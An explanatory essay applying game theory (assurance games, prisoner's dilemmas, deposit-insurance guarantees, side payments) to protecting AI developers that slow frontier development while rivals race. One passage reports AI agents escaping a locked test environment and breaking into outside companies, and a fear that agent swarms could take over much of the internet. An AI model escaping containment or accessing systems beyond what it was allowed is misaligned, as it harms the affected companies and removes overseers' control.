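# Protecting those who restrain AI development alone: guarantees, assurance contracts and conditional pledges

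## The choice a lone restrainer faces

A lone restrainer is a company or country that slows or holds back risky AI development while at least one rival continues at full speed. The rival may take the restrainer's customers, researchers or military edge, and expecting that loss can keep everyone racing even when all would rather slow down together. Economists and AI policy researchers have proposed several remedies, many borrowed from other fields, including guarantees modelled on deposit insurance, pledges that bind only once enough others sign, and promises that those who hold back will still get the technology.

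On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signers warn that AI may soon automate AI research, and that capabilities could then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. Each company and country, they write, is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing, which means slowing the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up. By 2 August the statement had 1,324 signatures (Willison, 2026), including those of the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. Leo Gao, a signer at OpenAI, added in a personal comment that no single actor is willing to stop alone.

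One of the signers, Dario Amodei, is the chief executive of Anthropic and could slow that company's research without asking any government. Whether it makes sense to ask anyway depends on what each developer expects the others to do, and a table with four numbers can show why.

### One table, two games

In this example, two frontier developers (companies or state projects building the most capable AI systems) each choose between restraint (slowing or withholding risky development) and racing (continuing at full speed), and neither can bind the other to a choice. The numbers are illustrative and show how good each result is for the developer in the left-hand column, counting profit, security and the danger of an accident together.

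| | The rival restrains | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **The developer restrains** | a = 9 | d = 0 |
| **The developer races** | b = 7 | c = 4 |

If both developers hold back, they share the market and have time for safety work (payoff a). A developer that races while its rival holds back wins the market but risks harm from its own hurried system, so its payoff, b, is slightly lower than a. If both race, neither gains a lasting lead and the danger is high (c). A developer that holds back alone loses ground and is still exposed to whatever its rival builds (d). The rival's payoffs are the same with the roles swapped.

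If both developers restrain, each gets 9, and one that switched to racing would get 7. If both race, each gets 4, and one that stopped would get 0. Both outcomes are therefore equilibria, meaning that neither developer gains by changing its own choice alone. The outcomes in which only one developer restrains are not equilibria, because the restrainer would do better to race (4 instead of 0) and the racer would do better to restrain (9 instead of 7).

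Both developers prefer the first equilibrium, where each gets 9, to the second, where each gets 4. But if they start in the second, neither can get out of it alone. The second is the bad equilibrium, in which all race although all would be better off if all restrained.

A game in which each party prefers to restrain if the others do, and to race if they do not, is an assurance game. It is also called a stag hunt, after a story of Rousseau's that *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) applied to relations between states. Hunters who cooperate trap a stag and all eat well, but a hunter who stays at his post while another chases a hare goes hungry.

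Two developers can both prefer joint restraint and still race. A developer that thinks its rival equally likely to restrain or race can expect 4.5 from restraining (half of 9 plus half of 0) and 5.5 from racing (half of 7 plus half of 4). So it races, and its rival, reasoning the same way, races too. If each instead thinks the other has an 80 percent chance of restraining, restraint becomes the better choice, with an expected payoff of 7.2 against 6.4 for racing. The technology and the developers' preferences are the same in both cases, and only their beliefs about each other differ.

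If b is changed to 11 and the other payoffs stay the same, racing against a restrained rival gives a higher payoff than joint restraint. A developer whose rival restrains gets 11 by racing and 9 by restraining, while one whose rival races gets 4 by racing and 0 by restraining. Racing is now a dominant strategy, meaning it is best whatever the rival does. In the only remaining equilibrium, both race and get 4 each, although both would get 9 if they restrained. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which a developer would race even if it were certain that its rival would restrain.

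The payoff for racing against a restrainer could rise from 7 to 11 if the winner's prize were larger or lasted longer, or if a developer thought its own haste less dangerous. Racing can also become the dominant choice if developers care only about their position relative to each other. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists an unwarranted focus on relative gains among the misconceptions worth correcting. Suppose each developer scores itself by its lead over the rival, using the original numbers. Joint restraint and joint racing are then both worth 0, racing against a restrainer is worth 7, and restraining alone is worth −7, so racing is better whatever the rival does. The same two developers would be in an assurance game if they cared about their own results.

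The two games are hard to tell apart from outside, because everyone may be racing in both. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) called the industry's position "the classic prisoner's dilemma", because all may be safer if all slow down, while any lab that slows alone risks defeat. That description covers a, c and d, but it fits the assurance game equally well, because the games differ in b, the payoff from racing while others hold back. Past appeals don't settle the question either. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published a letter calling on all labs to pause large training runs for six months, and no lab did. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) attributes this to a lack of confidence among the labs that the others would follow. That may well be right, but labs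 in a prisoner's dilemma would have ignored the letter too.

### Fear and temptation

A developer can therefore have two separate motives for racing. The first is fear of restraining alone, measured by c − d, the amount a party loses by holding back when its rival does not. The second is the temptation to exploit the others' restraint, measured by b − a. The fear is 4 in both versions of the table. The temptation is −2 in the assurance game, meaning there is none, and +2 in the prisoner's dilemma.

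*Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount* (Sen, 1967) distinguishes two games with many players in a discussion of how much a society should save. They are the "isolation paradox", which generalises the prisoner's dilemma, and the "assurance problem". As *Isolation, Assurance and Rules* (Hammond, 2008) restates them, the games differ only in what a player prefers when everyone else cooperates, which is to defect in the isolation paradox and to cooperate in the assurance problem. In Sen's version of the assurance problem, cooperation is a player's best choice only if all the others cooperate. With five frontier developers, one that kept racing would therefore be enough to pull the other four back into the race. Real developers may be much more forgiving of a rival that is far behind than of one that is close.

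The philosopher David Schmidtz made the same distinction in 1991 for public goods, such as flood defences that protect people whether or not they helped to pay. *Public Goods and the Justification for the State*, a summary of Schmidtz's argument on Libertarianism.org, gives the two reasons for not contributing. A person may expect others to provide enough and decide to enjoy the good for free, or may expect the project to fall short and not want to waste the money.

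Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, credits Sen and Schmidtz and illustrates the idea with numbers. A town needs a dike six feet high to hold back a rising river, and anything lower is useless. A townsperson who helps while the others stay home loses 100 in wasted effort and gets flooded anyway. If the others build the dike, the townsperson ends up with 900 by helping and 950 by shirking. The fear of wasted effort is therefore worth 100 and the temptation to free-ride 50, and together they make this a prisoner's dilemma. Tabarrok then imagines a town in which nobody would knowingly free-ride, but nobody knows this about the neighbours. The temptation is gone, but if each person expects the rest to stay home, everyone stays home and the town floods.

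In Anthropic's essay *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark state that the company expects it would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so. That is the preference of a party in an assurance game, with a above b. They also warn that the incentive to defect quietly from a joint pause is enormous, because whoever continues could inherit the lead, which attributes b above a to other developers. A company can sincerely hold the first preference while suspecting that its rival holds the second, and that suspicion is enough to make it race. If one developer has b = 7 and the other has b = 11, the second races whatever the first does, and the best the first can do is race as well. A company's stated willingness to slow if everyone else does is also weak evidence of its preferences, since a company in a prisoner's dilemma would gain by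 announcing it too.

Jervis argued that cooperation is more likely when being exploited does little harm (a higher d in the table), exploiting others gains little (a lower b), mutual cooperation brings large benefits (a higher a), mutual non-cooperation is bad for both sides (a lower c), and each side expects the other to cooperate. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield apply nearly the same list to AI companies, calling the conditions Low Exposure, Low Advantage, Shared Upside, Shared Downside and High Trust. Surprisingly, a lower c helps because it reduces the fear of restraining alone. If a mutual race came to look much more dangerous, so that c fell from 4 to 1 while d stayed at 0, that fear would shrink from 4 to 1, because there would be little left to lose by staying out. Formal models of the race depend on the same quantities. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues,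 2026), for example, finds outcomes ranging from a forced race to a stable moratorium, depending on how bad states think a loss of control would be.

### What the lone restrainer loses

The gap between c and d lumps together three losses that differ in who bears them and in whether anyone could make them good.

The most familiar loss is commercial, as revenue, staff and investors go to the rival. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports a small real example. In November 2026 Anthropic put off pretraining its next generation of models by at least six weeks, to January, to protect the models' weights (the files that contain the trained system) and improve their alignment. No safety or security incident forced the decision. Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, which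 delayed some launches, and it was moving more than 100 further staff from other work into alignment, security and safeguards. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week pause would hardly matter to a company two years ahead, but it can use up much of a lead of two or three months.

Restraint can also bring benefits that offset some of its losses. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead, but also that many recruits joined because of its responsible practices, and that rivals then took an interest in copying them. Amodei has an obvious stake in this account, but if it is even partly true, the commercial part of d is less bad than the lost sales alone would suggest, at least for modest restraint. A company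 that stopped for a year probably could not expect the same benefits.

The strategic loss is military or political weakness, and it concerns countries more than companies. Roussel and colleagues cite the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, which objected that a one-sided US moratorium would give China an enormous advantage. Axios reports the same fear among US labs and policymakers, who see Chinese models with freely downloadable weights closing the gap. Amodei, who wants the industry to slow, shares the concern and argues that authoritarian states must not be allowed to build powerful AI first. If an American company slows and a Chinese developer takes the lead, the United States and its allies become weaker, though their citizens had no part in the company's decision. Compensating the company for its lost revenue would not reduce that weakness.

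The catastrophic loss is harm from a rival's unsafe system, which strikes the restrainer along with everyone else. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. The damage was small, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) feared that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of agents could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models a catastrophe at any one lab as destroying every lab's stake, and finds that one lab's restraint removes much less of the danger than a common rule would.

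Most of the third loss appears in both c and d and cancels out of the difference, because the rival's dangerous system exists whether the developer restrains or races. Racing adds a second dangerous system. Counting only the risk of catastrophe, restraining alone therefore looks slightly better than racing, and this should narrow the gap between c and d.

An argument about who ends up in front can reverse the sign. Favaro and Clark write that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it merely lets the least cautious developers catch up, and that a pause by one lab would change the front-runner without producing the missing wider deliberation. If having a careful developer in front makes the whole race safer, then giving up that position also raises the risk of catastrophe. But Felstead observes that each lab may believe it is more careful than its competitors and conclude that it should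 keep going. They cannot all be right, since one of them is the least careful. A developer's estimate of its own d therefore depends partly on how careful it thinks it is, and a guarantor, who would have to cover the loss, has little reason to take that estimate on trust.

A mechanism can help a lone restrainer by raising d, so that the restrainer loses less by holding back while others race. Or it can leave d unchanged and ensure that nobody has to restrain until the others do.

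## How deposit insurance removes the bank run

Deposit insurance raises d by protecting people who leave their money in a bank while others rush to withdraw theirs. A depositor who trusts the insurance has no reason to join the rush. The United States set up a federal scheme in 1933, after a banking panic the previous winter. *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983) gives the standard explanation of why such schemes work. In the simplest version of its model, insurance prevents every run, so the insurer never pays out anything. If the same held for a lone restrainer, protection would cost almost nothing.

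### How a sound bank fails

Banks let people withdraw deposits at any time, but put the money into things that are hard to sell quickly. *Multiple Equilibria* (Dybvig, 2022) gives the example of a loan for a half-built shopping centre, which would fetch very little if the bank had to sell it today.

Diamond (2007), in *Banks and Liquidity Creation*, works through the model with 100 depositors who each put in 1. The bank buys an asset that returns 1 per unit if sold after one period and 2 if held for two. When they deposit, people don't know when they will need their money. After one period, 25 of them turn out to be impatient, meaning they need cash now and have no use for money later. The other 75 are patient and can wait. Only the depositors know their own type, so the bank has to let anyone withdraw.

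Someone who held the asset directly would get 1 if impatient and 2 if patient. People who dislike risk would give up some of the 2 to get more than 1 if they turn out to be impatient. The bank offers them this trade by promising 1.28 to anyone who withdraws early. If only the 25 impatient depositors do so, the bank sells 32 units of the asset to pay them. The remaining 68 double to 136, which gives each of the 75 patient depositors 1.813. Diamond measures the benefit of receiving an amount c as 1 − 1/c, so each extra unit is worth less than the one before. The average payment falls from 1.75 to 1.68, but the expected benefit rises from 0.375 to 0.391. No other early payment would give a higher expected benefit.

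The trouble is that the bank has promised 1.28 per depositor and can raise only 1 per depositor in a hurry. If a fraction f of the depositors withdraw early, each depositor who waits gets

2 × (1 − 1.28f) / (1 − f).

| Number who withdraw early | Each early withdrawer gets | Each depositor who waits gets |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.28 | 1.81 |
| 40 | 1.28 | 1.63 |
| 56 | 1.28 | 1.29 |
| 57 | 1.28 | 1.26 |
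| 70 | 1.28 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 1.28 for the first 78, almost nothing for the rest | (nobody waits) |

Depositors who wait get less than those who withdraw once more than 56.25 percent withdraw. Since the 25 impatient depositors always withdraw, only 32 of the 75 patient ones need to join them to pass that point. The bank is empty by the 79th withdrawal.

A patient depositor who expects only the impatient to withdraw does better by waiting, receiving 1.81 instead of 1.28. If she expects everybody to withdraw, she would get nothing by waiting, so she joins the queue, hoping to be near the front. Each expectation comes true if everyone holds it, so there are two equilibria, one in which the patient wait and one in which everybody runs. The run leaves depositors worse off than they would be without the bank, because they face a gamble that pays 1 on average when they could have had at least 1 for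 certain.

For a patient depositor, the four payoffs from the developers' table are a = 1.81 (all the patient wait), b = 1.28 (the depositor withdraws while the others wait), c = 1 on average (everyone withdraws) and d = 0 (the depositor waits alone). Since a is above b and c is above d, this is an assurance game, in which a patient depositor's only reason to withdraw is fear that the others will.

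The bank in this example has done nothing wrong, and its asset carries no risk. Dybvig defends that assumption by saying that everybody already knows a bank with bad assets can fail. The run starts when depositors' expectations of one another change, and almost anything could change them. Diamond mentions a newspaper story about a bank's poor performance. It could start a run even if many readers knew it was wrong, because they might expect others to act on it.

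### Closing the window

Before governments insured deposits, American banks regularly stopped runs by refusing to pay out, a step known as suspension of convertibility. In Diamond's example, the bank announces that it will stop paying after 25 withdrawals. It then sells only 32 units of its asset, however many people queue, and every patient depositor who waits gets 1.81. Waiting becomes a dominant strategy for patient depositors, so nobody runs and the bank never has to refuse anyone. Any cut-off between 25 and 56 would have this effect, and the scheme needs no outside money.

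Suspension works perfectly only if the bank knows how many people really need cash. If the number varies and one day reaches 70, a bank that stops paying after 56 withdrawals turns away 14 people in need, and it cannot tell them from those who are merely frightened. Diamond and Dybvig prove more generally that when the number is unpredictable, no contract that pays people in order of arrival can share the risk ideally. The right payment for the first person in the queue depends on how many will come later, which the bank doesn't know yet.

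Depositors must also believe that the bank will close at the right moment, and Diamond points out that banks usually decide this at their own discretion. Dybvig adds that the prospect of closure may provoke a run, as people try to withdraw their money before the bank closes. In the model, a patient depositor has no reason to do this, because one who is shut out still gets 1.81. Real depositors have more reason to hurry, because they can't be sure that they won't need their money next week.

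### The insurance result

With government deposit insurance, depositors can count on the bank's promise however many of them withdraw. In the model, this is possible because the government sets a tax after it has seen how many people withdrew.

If no more than 25 depositors withdraw, the tax is zero and everyone gets the usual 1.28 or 1.81. If more withdraw, the government takes back 0.28 of every 1.28 paid out, a tax of about 22 percent, and returns the money to the bank. Suppose 80 people withdraw. They receive a total of 102.4 and pay back 22.4, so the run uses up 80 units of the bank's asset. The other 20 units double to 40, and the 20 people who waited get 2 each.

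A patient depositor therefore gets 1.81 by waiting and 1.28 by withdrawing if there is no run, and 2 by waiting and 1 by withdrawing if there is one. Waiting is better either way, so it is a dominant strategy and the run never starts. This is Diamond and Dybvig's Proposition 2. In the table's notation, the insurance raises d from 0 to 2 and leaves c at 1, so the fear of waiting alone, c − d, falls from 1 to −1.

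Deposit insurance protects depositors who wait by taking money back from those who ran. Diamond explains that in a full run the promise can't be kept any other way unless somebody brings in outside resources. A bank can't recover money it has already paid out, but a government can tax it. A guarantor without the power to tax could still prevent the run by promising 1.81 to everyone who waits and letting the runners keep their 1.28. But if 80 people withdrew anyway, the guarantor would have to pay about 39 from its own funds, for a bank that started with 100.

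Diamond and Dybvig's famous conclusion is that if people believe the insurer, "the promise will not need to be fulfilled", since the run that would trigger it does not happen. This holds exactly when the number of impatient depositors is predictable. The government then needs only the power to levy some tax, however clumsy, because it will never levy it. If the number varies from day to day, the government would ideally levy a tax even when nobody panics, to reduce the early payment on days when many people need cash. A government that could use only a cruder tax would impose real costs, and Diamond and Dybvig accept that with a bad enough tax people would be better off uninsured.

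The same reasoning explains why Diamond and Dybvig want a guarantor that can tax or create money. A private insurer has to hold reserves to be believed, and its reserves limit how much it can promise. To pay all 100 depositors their 1.28 on the same day, it would need 28 in cash on top of everything the bank could raise by selling its assets. That cash could not earn the long-term return, so fully reserved private insurance would defeat much of the purpose of having a bank. They do allow for a small fringe of private insurers, limited by the collateral they can put up. Diamond also prefers an insurance law to emergency lending by a central bank, because the law commits the government in advance, while a central bank may decide not to lend, as the Federal Reserve too often did in the 1930s.

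### Insuring the first to adopt

Diamond and Dybvig compare their result with an insurance scheme in Dybvig and Spatt's *Adoption externalities as public goods* (1983), which is a closer precedent for protecting lone restrainers because it doesn't involve banks. Dybvig and Spatt study yes-or-no choices whose benefit depends on how many others take the action. Dybvig's example is the telephone. If all your friends have one, you will probably pay for one too, but if nobody has one, it is useless to you. So there is an equilibrium in which many people buy telephones and a worse one in which nobody does. The analysis also covers actions that harm others, where people provide the public good by *not* acting. Holding back from a risky technology is such a choice.

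Their remedy is to guarantee a minimum number of adopters. In a simple version with invented numbers, 100 people can each buy a telephone for 40, and a telephone is worth 1 to its owner for every other person who has one. If everyone buys, each gains 59 (99 minus 40), but a person who buys alone loses 40. The government now promises to pay every buyer 1 for each person who doesn't buy. A buyer then gains 59 whatever the others do, so everyone buys and the government pays nothing.

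Dybvig contrasts this with Jeffrey Rohlfs's earlier proposal to give early adopters a discount. The discount costs money even when it succeeds, whereas the guarantee costs money only if it fails.

The guarantee can be expensive if the government misjudges how many people want a telephone. If 20 of the 100 had no use for one at any price, the promise would still persuade the other 80 to buy, but the government would owe each of them 20, a total of 1,600. A guarantee of 80 adopters would also have persuaded those 80 and cost nothing. A cautious government has some room for error, since even a guarantee of 50 would do. A buyer assured of 49 others still gains 9.

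Park (2003), in *A Simple Inducement Scheme to Overcome Adoption Externalities*, examines the harder case in which each person's taste is private and the organiser knows only how likely each taste is. Any number of people might then adopt, and no scheme can avoid paying out some of the time. Park proposes charging every adopter a fixed fee and sharing a fixed prize among them. If the fee were 10 and the prize 800, then 80 adopters would each get their 10 back, while 20 adopters would get 40 each, which compensates them for the small turnout. The organiser loses money when turnout is low and makes money when it is high. Park shows that such a scheme can bring about the best equilibrium available without any scheme, and break even on average. The organiser still needs enough money to cover the losses when turnout is low.

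A second limit, as Park explains, is that even the best equilibrium has too few adopters from society's point of view, because people ignore the benefit that their own telephone brings to others. Dybvig and Spatt offer a separate scheme to correct this, which does cost money. Insurance can bring people to the outcome they would choose if they trusted one another, but somebody has to pay to get them to do more than that.

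### Runs in the laboratory and in real banks

Economists have tested these ideas by asking volunteers to play depositors for money. Madiès (2001), in *Self-fulfilling bank panics*, put 80 participants into groups of 10, all playing patient depositors. In each round a participant could withdraw 40 units early or 45 late. If more than three people withdrew early, the bank ran out of money after paying the first three, and everybody else got nothing. These conditions favour panic, since waiting earns only a little more and the bank is fragile.

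In the first session of 30 rounds, participants withdrew early 62 percent of the time, and the bank ran out of money in 85 percent of rounds. The theory predicts runs by all ten depositors, but these occurred in only 3 percent of rounds. Usually between four and nine people ran while the rest waited and lost everything, so participants often failed to settle on either equilibrium.

Madiès then stopped the game, had everyone reread the instructions and played the same session again. Early withdrawals fell to 23 percent, and six of the eight groups stopped panicking. Madiès treats the break as a long suspension of withdrawals and concludes that it can cure a panic but not prevent one, because people were about as nervous in the first round of the new session as in the first round of the old one. A simpler explanation is that people had learned the game. Practice also makes it harder to interpret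 the later sessions, where early withdrawals fell to 12 percent when waiting paid more and then to 4 percent when the bank could survive more withdrawals.

*An experimental exploration of self-fulfilling banking panics* (Madiès, 2006) added deposit insurance in a later version of the experiment. Only full coverage prevented panics. Insuring 75 percent of deposits was not enough, and runs were more severe at 25 percent. This may be because partial insurance reduces the loss from waiting alone but still leaves a frightened depositor with a reason to run. On the payoffs of the first experiment, 75 percent of the 45 paid for waiting is about 34, which is less than the 40 an early withdrawer could hope for.

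Schotter and Yorulmazer (2009), in *On the dynamics and severity of bank runs*, are more positive about partial cover and find that even limited insurance makes runs less severe. The two results are compatible, because a run can be milder without disappearing. Participants in the 2009 study were also more willing to leave their money in when they expected to learn more about the crisis as it went on.

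Insurance can also fall short because its fund is too small. In *Experimental evidence on bank runs under partial deposit insurance*, the fund could not cover all deposits, so each person's protection depended on how many others ran. Runs were frequent, and more so when participants had only a rough idea of the fund's size. If an insurer can pay only when few people claim, depositors still have to guess what the others will do, which is the problem insurance was supposed to solve.

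Real bank failures show the same weakness in partial cover. When Continental Illinois got into trouble in 1984, many depositors above the insured limit ran, and the regulators ended up covering most of them anyway. Dybvig concludes that the authorities bore the cost of full insurance but got only part of the benefit. Something similar happened in March 2023 at Silicon Valley Bank, where more than 90 percent of deposits were above the insured limit of $250,000. Customers withdrew $42 billion in a single day, and the authorities guaranteed all deposits two days after the bank failed. The bank had large losses on its bonds and its customers had good reason to worry, so the run was not purely a panic.

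### What the insurance costs

Deposit insurance costs the insurer nothing in Diamond and Dybvig's model because the bank is always sound. Madiès, reviewing historical work by Gary Gorton and Charles Calomiris, reports that most past banking panics seem to have begun with information that banks were in trouble. Depositors in such a bank may lose money even if nobody runs, and the insurer then has to pay. *Banking on Experiments?*, a survey of laboratory work on banking crises, notes that the best policy, including whether to insure deposits at all, depends on why the crises happen.

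Deposit insurance also creates moral hazard, the tendency of insured parties to take more risk because someone else bears the loss. Insured depositors have little reason to check what their bank does with their money, and they accept the same interest rate from a reckless bank as from a careful one. Many economists blamed moral hazard for the collapse of American savings and loan associations in the late 1980s, when every institution paid the same insurance rate regardless of risk. Diamond and Dybvig left moral hazard out of their model by making the bank's asset riskless, and they expected that insurance would need some regulation alongside it.

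Madiès's participants ran unless their deposits were fully insured, and Madiès concludes that lower coverage is the wrong way to deal with moral hazard, even though it leaves depositors some reason to be careful. Regulators therefore have to supervise the banks directly.

Allen, Carletti and colleagues (2018), in *Government Guarantees and Financial Stability*, modelled banks that can fail because of panic or a poor outlook, and that can change their behaviour once the government protects them. The bank's project may fail, and each depositor receives a slightly different signal of how likely it is to succeed. Economists call this setting a global game. These small differences leave only one equilibrium, in which depositors run whenever the outlook falls below a certain threshold, which makes it possible to calculate how often runs happen. Some runs are panics, which would not occur if depositors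 trusted one another to wait. In others, the outlook is so poor that depositors would withdraw even if they expected all the other patient depositors to wait.

Allen and colleagues compare three kinds of guarantee in a numerical example:

| Guarantee | Chance of a run | Promised early payment | Change in welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.3% | 1.008 | |
| Against panics only | 48.8% | 1.108 | +0.11% |
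| Against panics and project failure | 38.0% | 1.126 | +0.78% |
| Standard deposit insurance (a minimum of 0.27 in every case) | 37.3% | 1.014 | +0.45% |

The guarantee that covers only panics is the closest to Diamond and Dybvig's. Announcing it is enough to eliminate panics, and it costs the government nothing, yet runs become more common. Panics had accounted for only about 1 of the 46 percentage points. Without them, banks can promise more to people who withdraw early, which makes depositors quicker to withdraw when the outlook is poor. Depositors are still better off overall, because they are better protected if they suddenly need cash. The banks in this example are serving their customers, and nobody is exploiting the guarantee.

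A guarantee that does more good than harm can therefore make crises more frequent. Allen and colleagues note that their result is consistent with evidence from Demirgüç-Kunt and Detragiache (1998) and urge caution in interpreting such findings. A higher rate of crises in countries with insurance does not by itself show that the insurance was a mistake. However, their model leaves out banks' choice of investments, where the classic form of moral hazard arises, and they acknowledge that adding it might reveal drawbacks. The other two schemes do more to reduce runs, but the government has to pay when projects fail.

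### Depositors and developers

A depositor choosing whether to wait or withdraw is in a similar position to a developer choosing whether to hold back or race. Impatient depositors are like developers that would race whatever anyone else did. Diamond's bank can cope with withdrawals by its 25 impatient depositors and up to 31 others before the rest lose their reason to wait. A handful of frontier developers may have much less slack, especially if one determined racer is enough to make the rest race too.

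The analogy between bank runs and AI races fails in one important respect, because racing is harder to observe than withdrawals. A bank records each withdrawal as it happens, and both the tax in Proposition 2 and the rule that stops withdrawals after the 25th depend on the total. *Running Out of Bank Runs* (2023) treats the run as a stag hunt in which people may change their minds after watching what others do, and finds that this makes a run less likely in some circumstances. An AI developer, however, can train a model in private while publicly promising to hold back, and outsiders may disagree about what counts as full speed. A guarantor would have to establish that somebody else was racing before it could compensate a lone restrainer.

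## How large a guarantee to a lone restrainer must be

Suppose for now that a guarantor can see who is racing and that everybody trusts it to keep its promises. It promises to compensate any developer that restrains while its rival races, which raises the payoff for restraining alone from d = 0 to g. The other payoffs remain a = 9 if both restrain, b = 7 for racing against a restrainer and c = 4 if both race. Payoffs combine profit, security and danger, so the compensation need not be money, but it has to be worth g to the developer.

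### Full and partial cover

A developer whose rival restrains already prefers restraint, by 9 to 7. A developer whose rival races gets 4 by racing too, so it will hold back only if the guarantee is worth more than 4. A full guarantee therefore needs

g > c − d.

With g = 5, restraint yields 9 or 5, depending on what the rival does, and racing yields 7 or 4. Restraint is now a dominant strategy, so both developers restrain and the guarantor pays nothing.

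A smaller guarantee can still help, because it lowers the confidence in the rival that a developer needs before it will restrain. Let p be the chance that the rival restrains, as the developer sees it. Restraining is worth 9p + g(1 − p) and racing is worth 7p + 4(1 − p). The two are equal at

p* = (c − d − g) / ((c − d − g) + (a − b)),

and the developer restrains if p is higher than this. The term c − d − g is the part of the fear that the guarantee leaves uncovered, and a − b is what a developer gives up by racing against a restrainer.

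| Guarantee g | Fear left uncovered | Confidence needed, p* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 67% |
| 1 | 3 | 60% |
| 2 | 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 1 | 33% |
| 5 | none | 0% |

In a game with two equilibria, the risk-dominant choice is the one a player would make if it thought the other player equally likely to race or restrain. Without a guarantee, racing is risk dominant, with an expected payoff of 5.5 against 4.5 for restraint. The two are equal at g = 2, and at g = 3 restraint has the higher expected payoff, 6 against 5.5. Restraint becomes risk dominant once g exceeds (c − d) − (a − b), which here is 2, half of what full cover requires.

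A partial guarantee leaves in place the equilibrium in which both developers race. With g = 3, a developer that is sure its rival will race still prefers to race, because racing gives it 4 and restraining gives it 3. If one developer restrains because it wrongly expects its rival to do the same, the guarantor has to pay it 3, and the developer is still worse off than if it had raced.

*The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2020) reports an experiment that comes close to testing partial guarantees, although it was not designed to. Seventy students played 16 stag hunts side by side for 15 rounds, with a new partner each round. In every game, two cooperators earned 90 points each and two defectors earned 60. In four of the games, defecting against a cooperator earned 45, and only the lone cooperator's payoff differed, as it would under guarantees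 of different sizes.

| Lone cooperator's payoff | Confidence needed, p* | Share cooperating in round 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 53% | 19% |
| 20 | 47% | 40% |
| 30 | 40% | 80% |
| 40 | 31% | 96% |

Cooperation was risk dominant once the payoff for cooperating alone reached 20 points, but at 20 points most people still defected. Most of the improvement came when the payoff rose well past that threshold. Raising it worked less well in the four games where defecting against a cooperator earned 85 points, which made cooperating barely better even with a willing partner. In those games, the same increase, from 10 points to 40, raised cooperation from 9 to 50 percent.

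A guarantor could not calculate an exact g from these results. In one game where cooperation was risk dominant, more than 90 percent of participants in one session were cooperating by the end, but fewer than 20 percent in another. When Dal Bó and colleagues had people play a single game by itself, cooperation climbed to high levels even where it was not risk dominant. Still, in both kinds of experiment, people cooperated more when cooperation was more robust to doubt about the partner.

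A guarantee can also be too large. If g were 12, one developer could race and earn 7 while the other restrained and collected 12. Their total of 19 would exceed the 18 from joint restraint, and they could agree in private to split it. The guarantee should therefore stay below 2a − b − d, which is 11 here. That leaves a wide range, from 4 to 11, which shrinks as the payoff from racing alone grows.

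### When the temptation remains

If b is 11, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and the same guarantee of 5 gives different results.

| | The rival restrains | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **The developer restrains** | 9 | 5 |
| **The developer races** | 11 | 4 |

Each developer now wants to do the opposite of its rival. In both stable outcomes, one developer restrains, the other exploits it, and the guarantor pays 5. Each would rather be the one that races, so both may race for a while, hoping the other will restrain. A larger guarantee would only increase the guarantor's payment, because it doesn't affect the choice between 9 and 11.

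After subtracting the guarantor's payment of 5, the total is 11, which is better than the total of 8 if both race. But one dangerous project is still running at full speed, and the guarantor is paying that project's rival not to compete with it.

Monderer and Tennenholtz (2011), in *K-Implementation*, worked out in general when a promise can be free. They consider an outsider who can influence a game only by promising payments that depend on what everyone does, and whose promises the players believe. In one example, two computer users each choose between a fast server, worth 6 to someone who has it alone, and a slow one, worth 4. Sharing a server halves its value. The outsider wants them to use different servers, so it promises the first user 10 if both pick the fast one and the second user 10 if both pick the slow one. The fast server is now the first user's best choice whatever the second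 does, and the slow one is the second user's best choice whatever the first does. They choose different servers, and the outsider owes nothing.

Monderer and Tennenholtz's Theorem 1 gives the lowest price of making any chosen outcome dominant. The price is the sum, over all players, of the most each could gain by departing from that outcome while everyone else sticks to it. It is zero if and only if the outcome is already an equilibrium, because that is when nobody gains by departing. Dybvig and Spatt's guarantee to telephone buyers, which the paper cites as an earlier example, was free for this reason.

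Joint restraint is an equilibrium when b = 7, so its price is zero. When b = 11, each developer gains 2 by departing, and the price is 4. To secure joint restraint, the outsider would have to pay each developer slightly more than 2 when both restrain, and promise slightly more than 4 to one that restrains alone. Since both would then restrain, it would make only the payments for joint restraint, a little over 4 in total, for as long as the restraint lasted. That is less than the 5 it pays under the lone-restrainer guarantee, even though that guarantee secures restraint from only one developer.

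The zero price assumes that the outsider knows the payoffs. Monderer and Tennenholtz show that free implementation is in general impossible when players have private information, which limits a guarantor that has to rely on developers' reports of their own losses.

### Making the racer pay

The price of 4 arises because the outsider can give money but can't take it. If it could also make a racer pay, it could deal with temptation and fear together. Suppose a developer that races against a restrainer must hand over an amount g to it. With b = 11 and g = 5, the table becomes:

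| | The rival restrains | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **The developer restrains** | 9 | 0 + 5 = 5 |
| **The developer races** | 11 − 5 = 6 | 4 |

Restraint is better in both columns. Against a restrainer, it beats racing when g is more than b − a (here 2), and against a racer, when g is more than c − d (here 4). Any g above the larger of the two makes restraint dominant, so both sides restrain and nobody pays anything. If the payoff from racing against a restrainer, b, rose to 15, b − a would be 6 and g would have to exceed 6.

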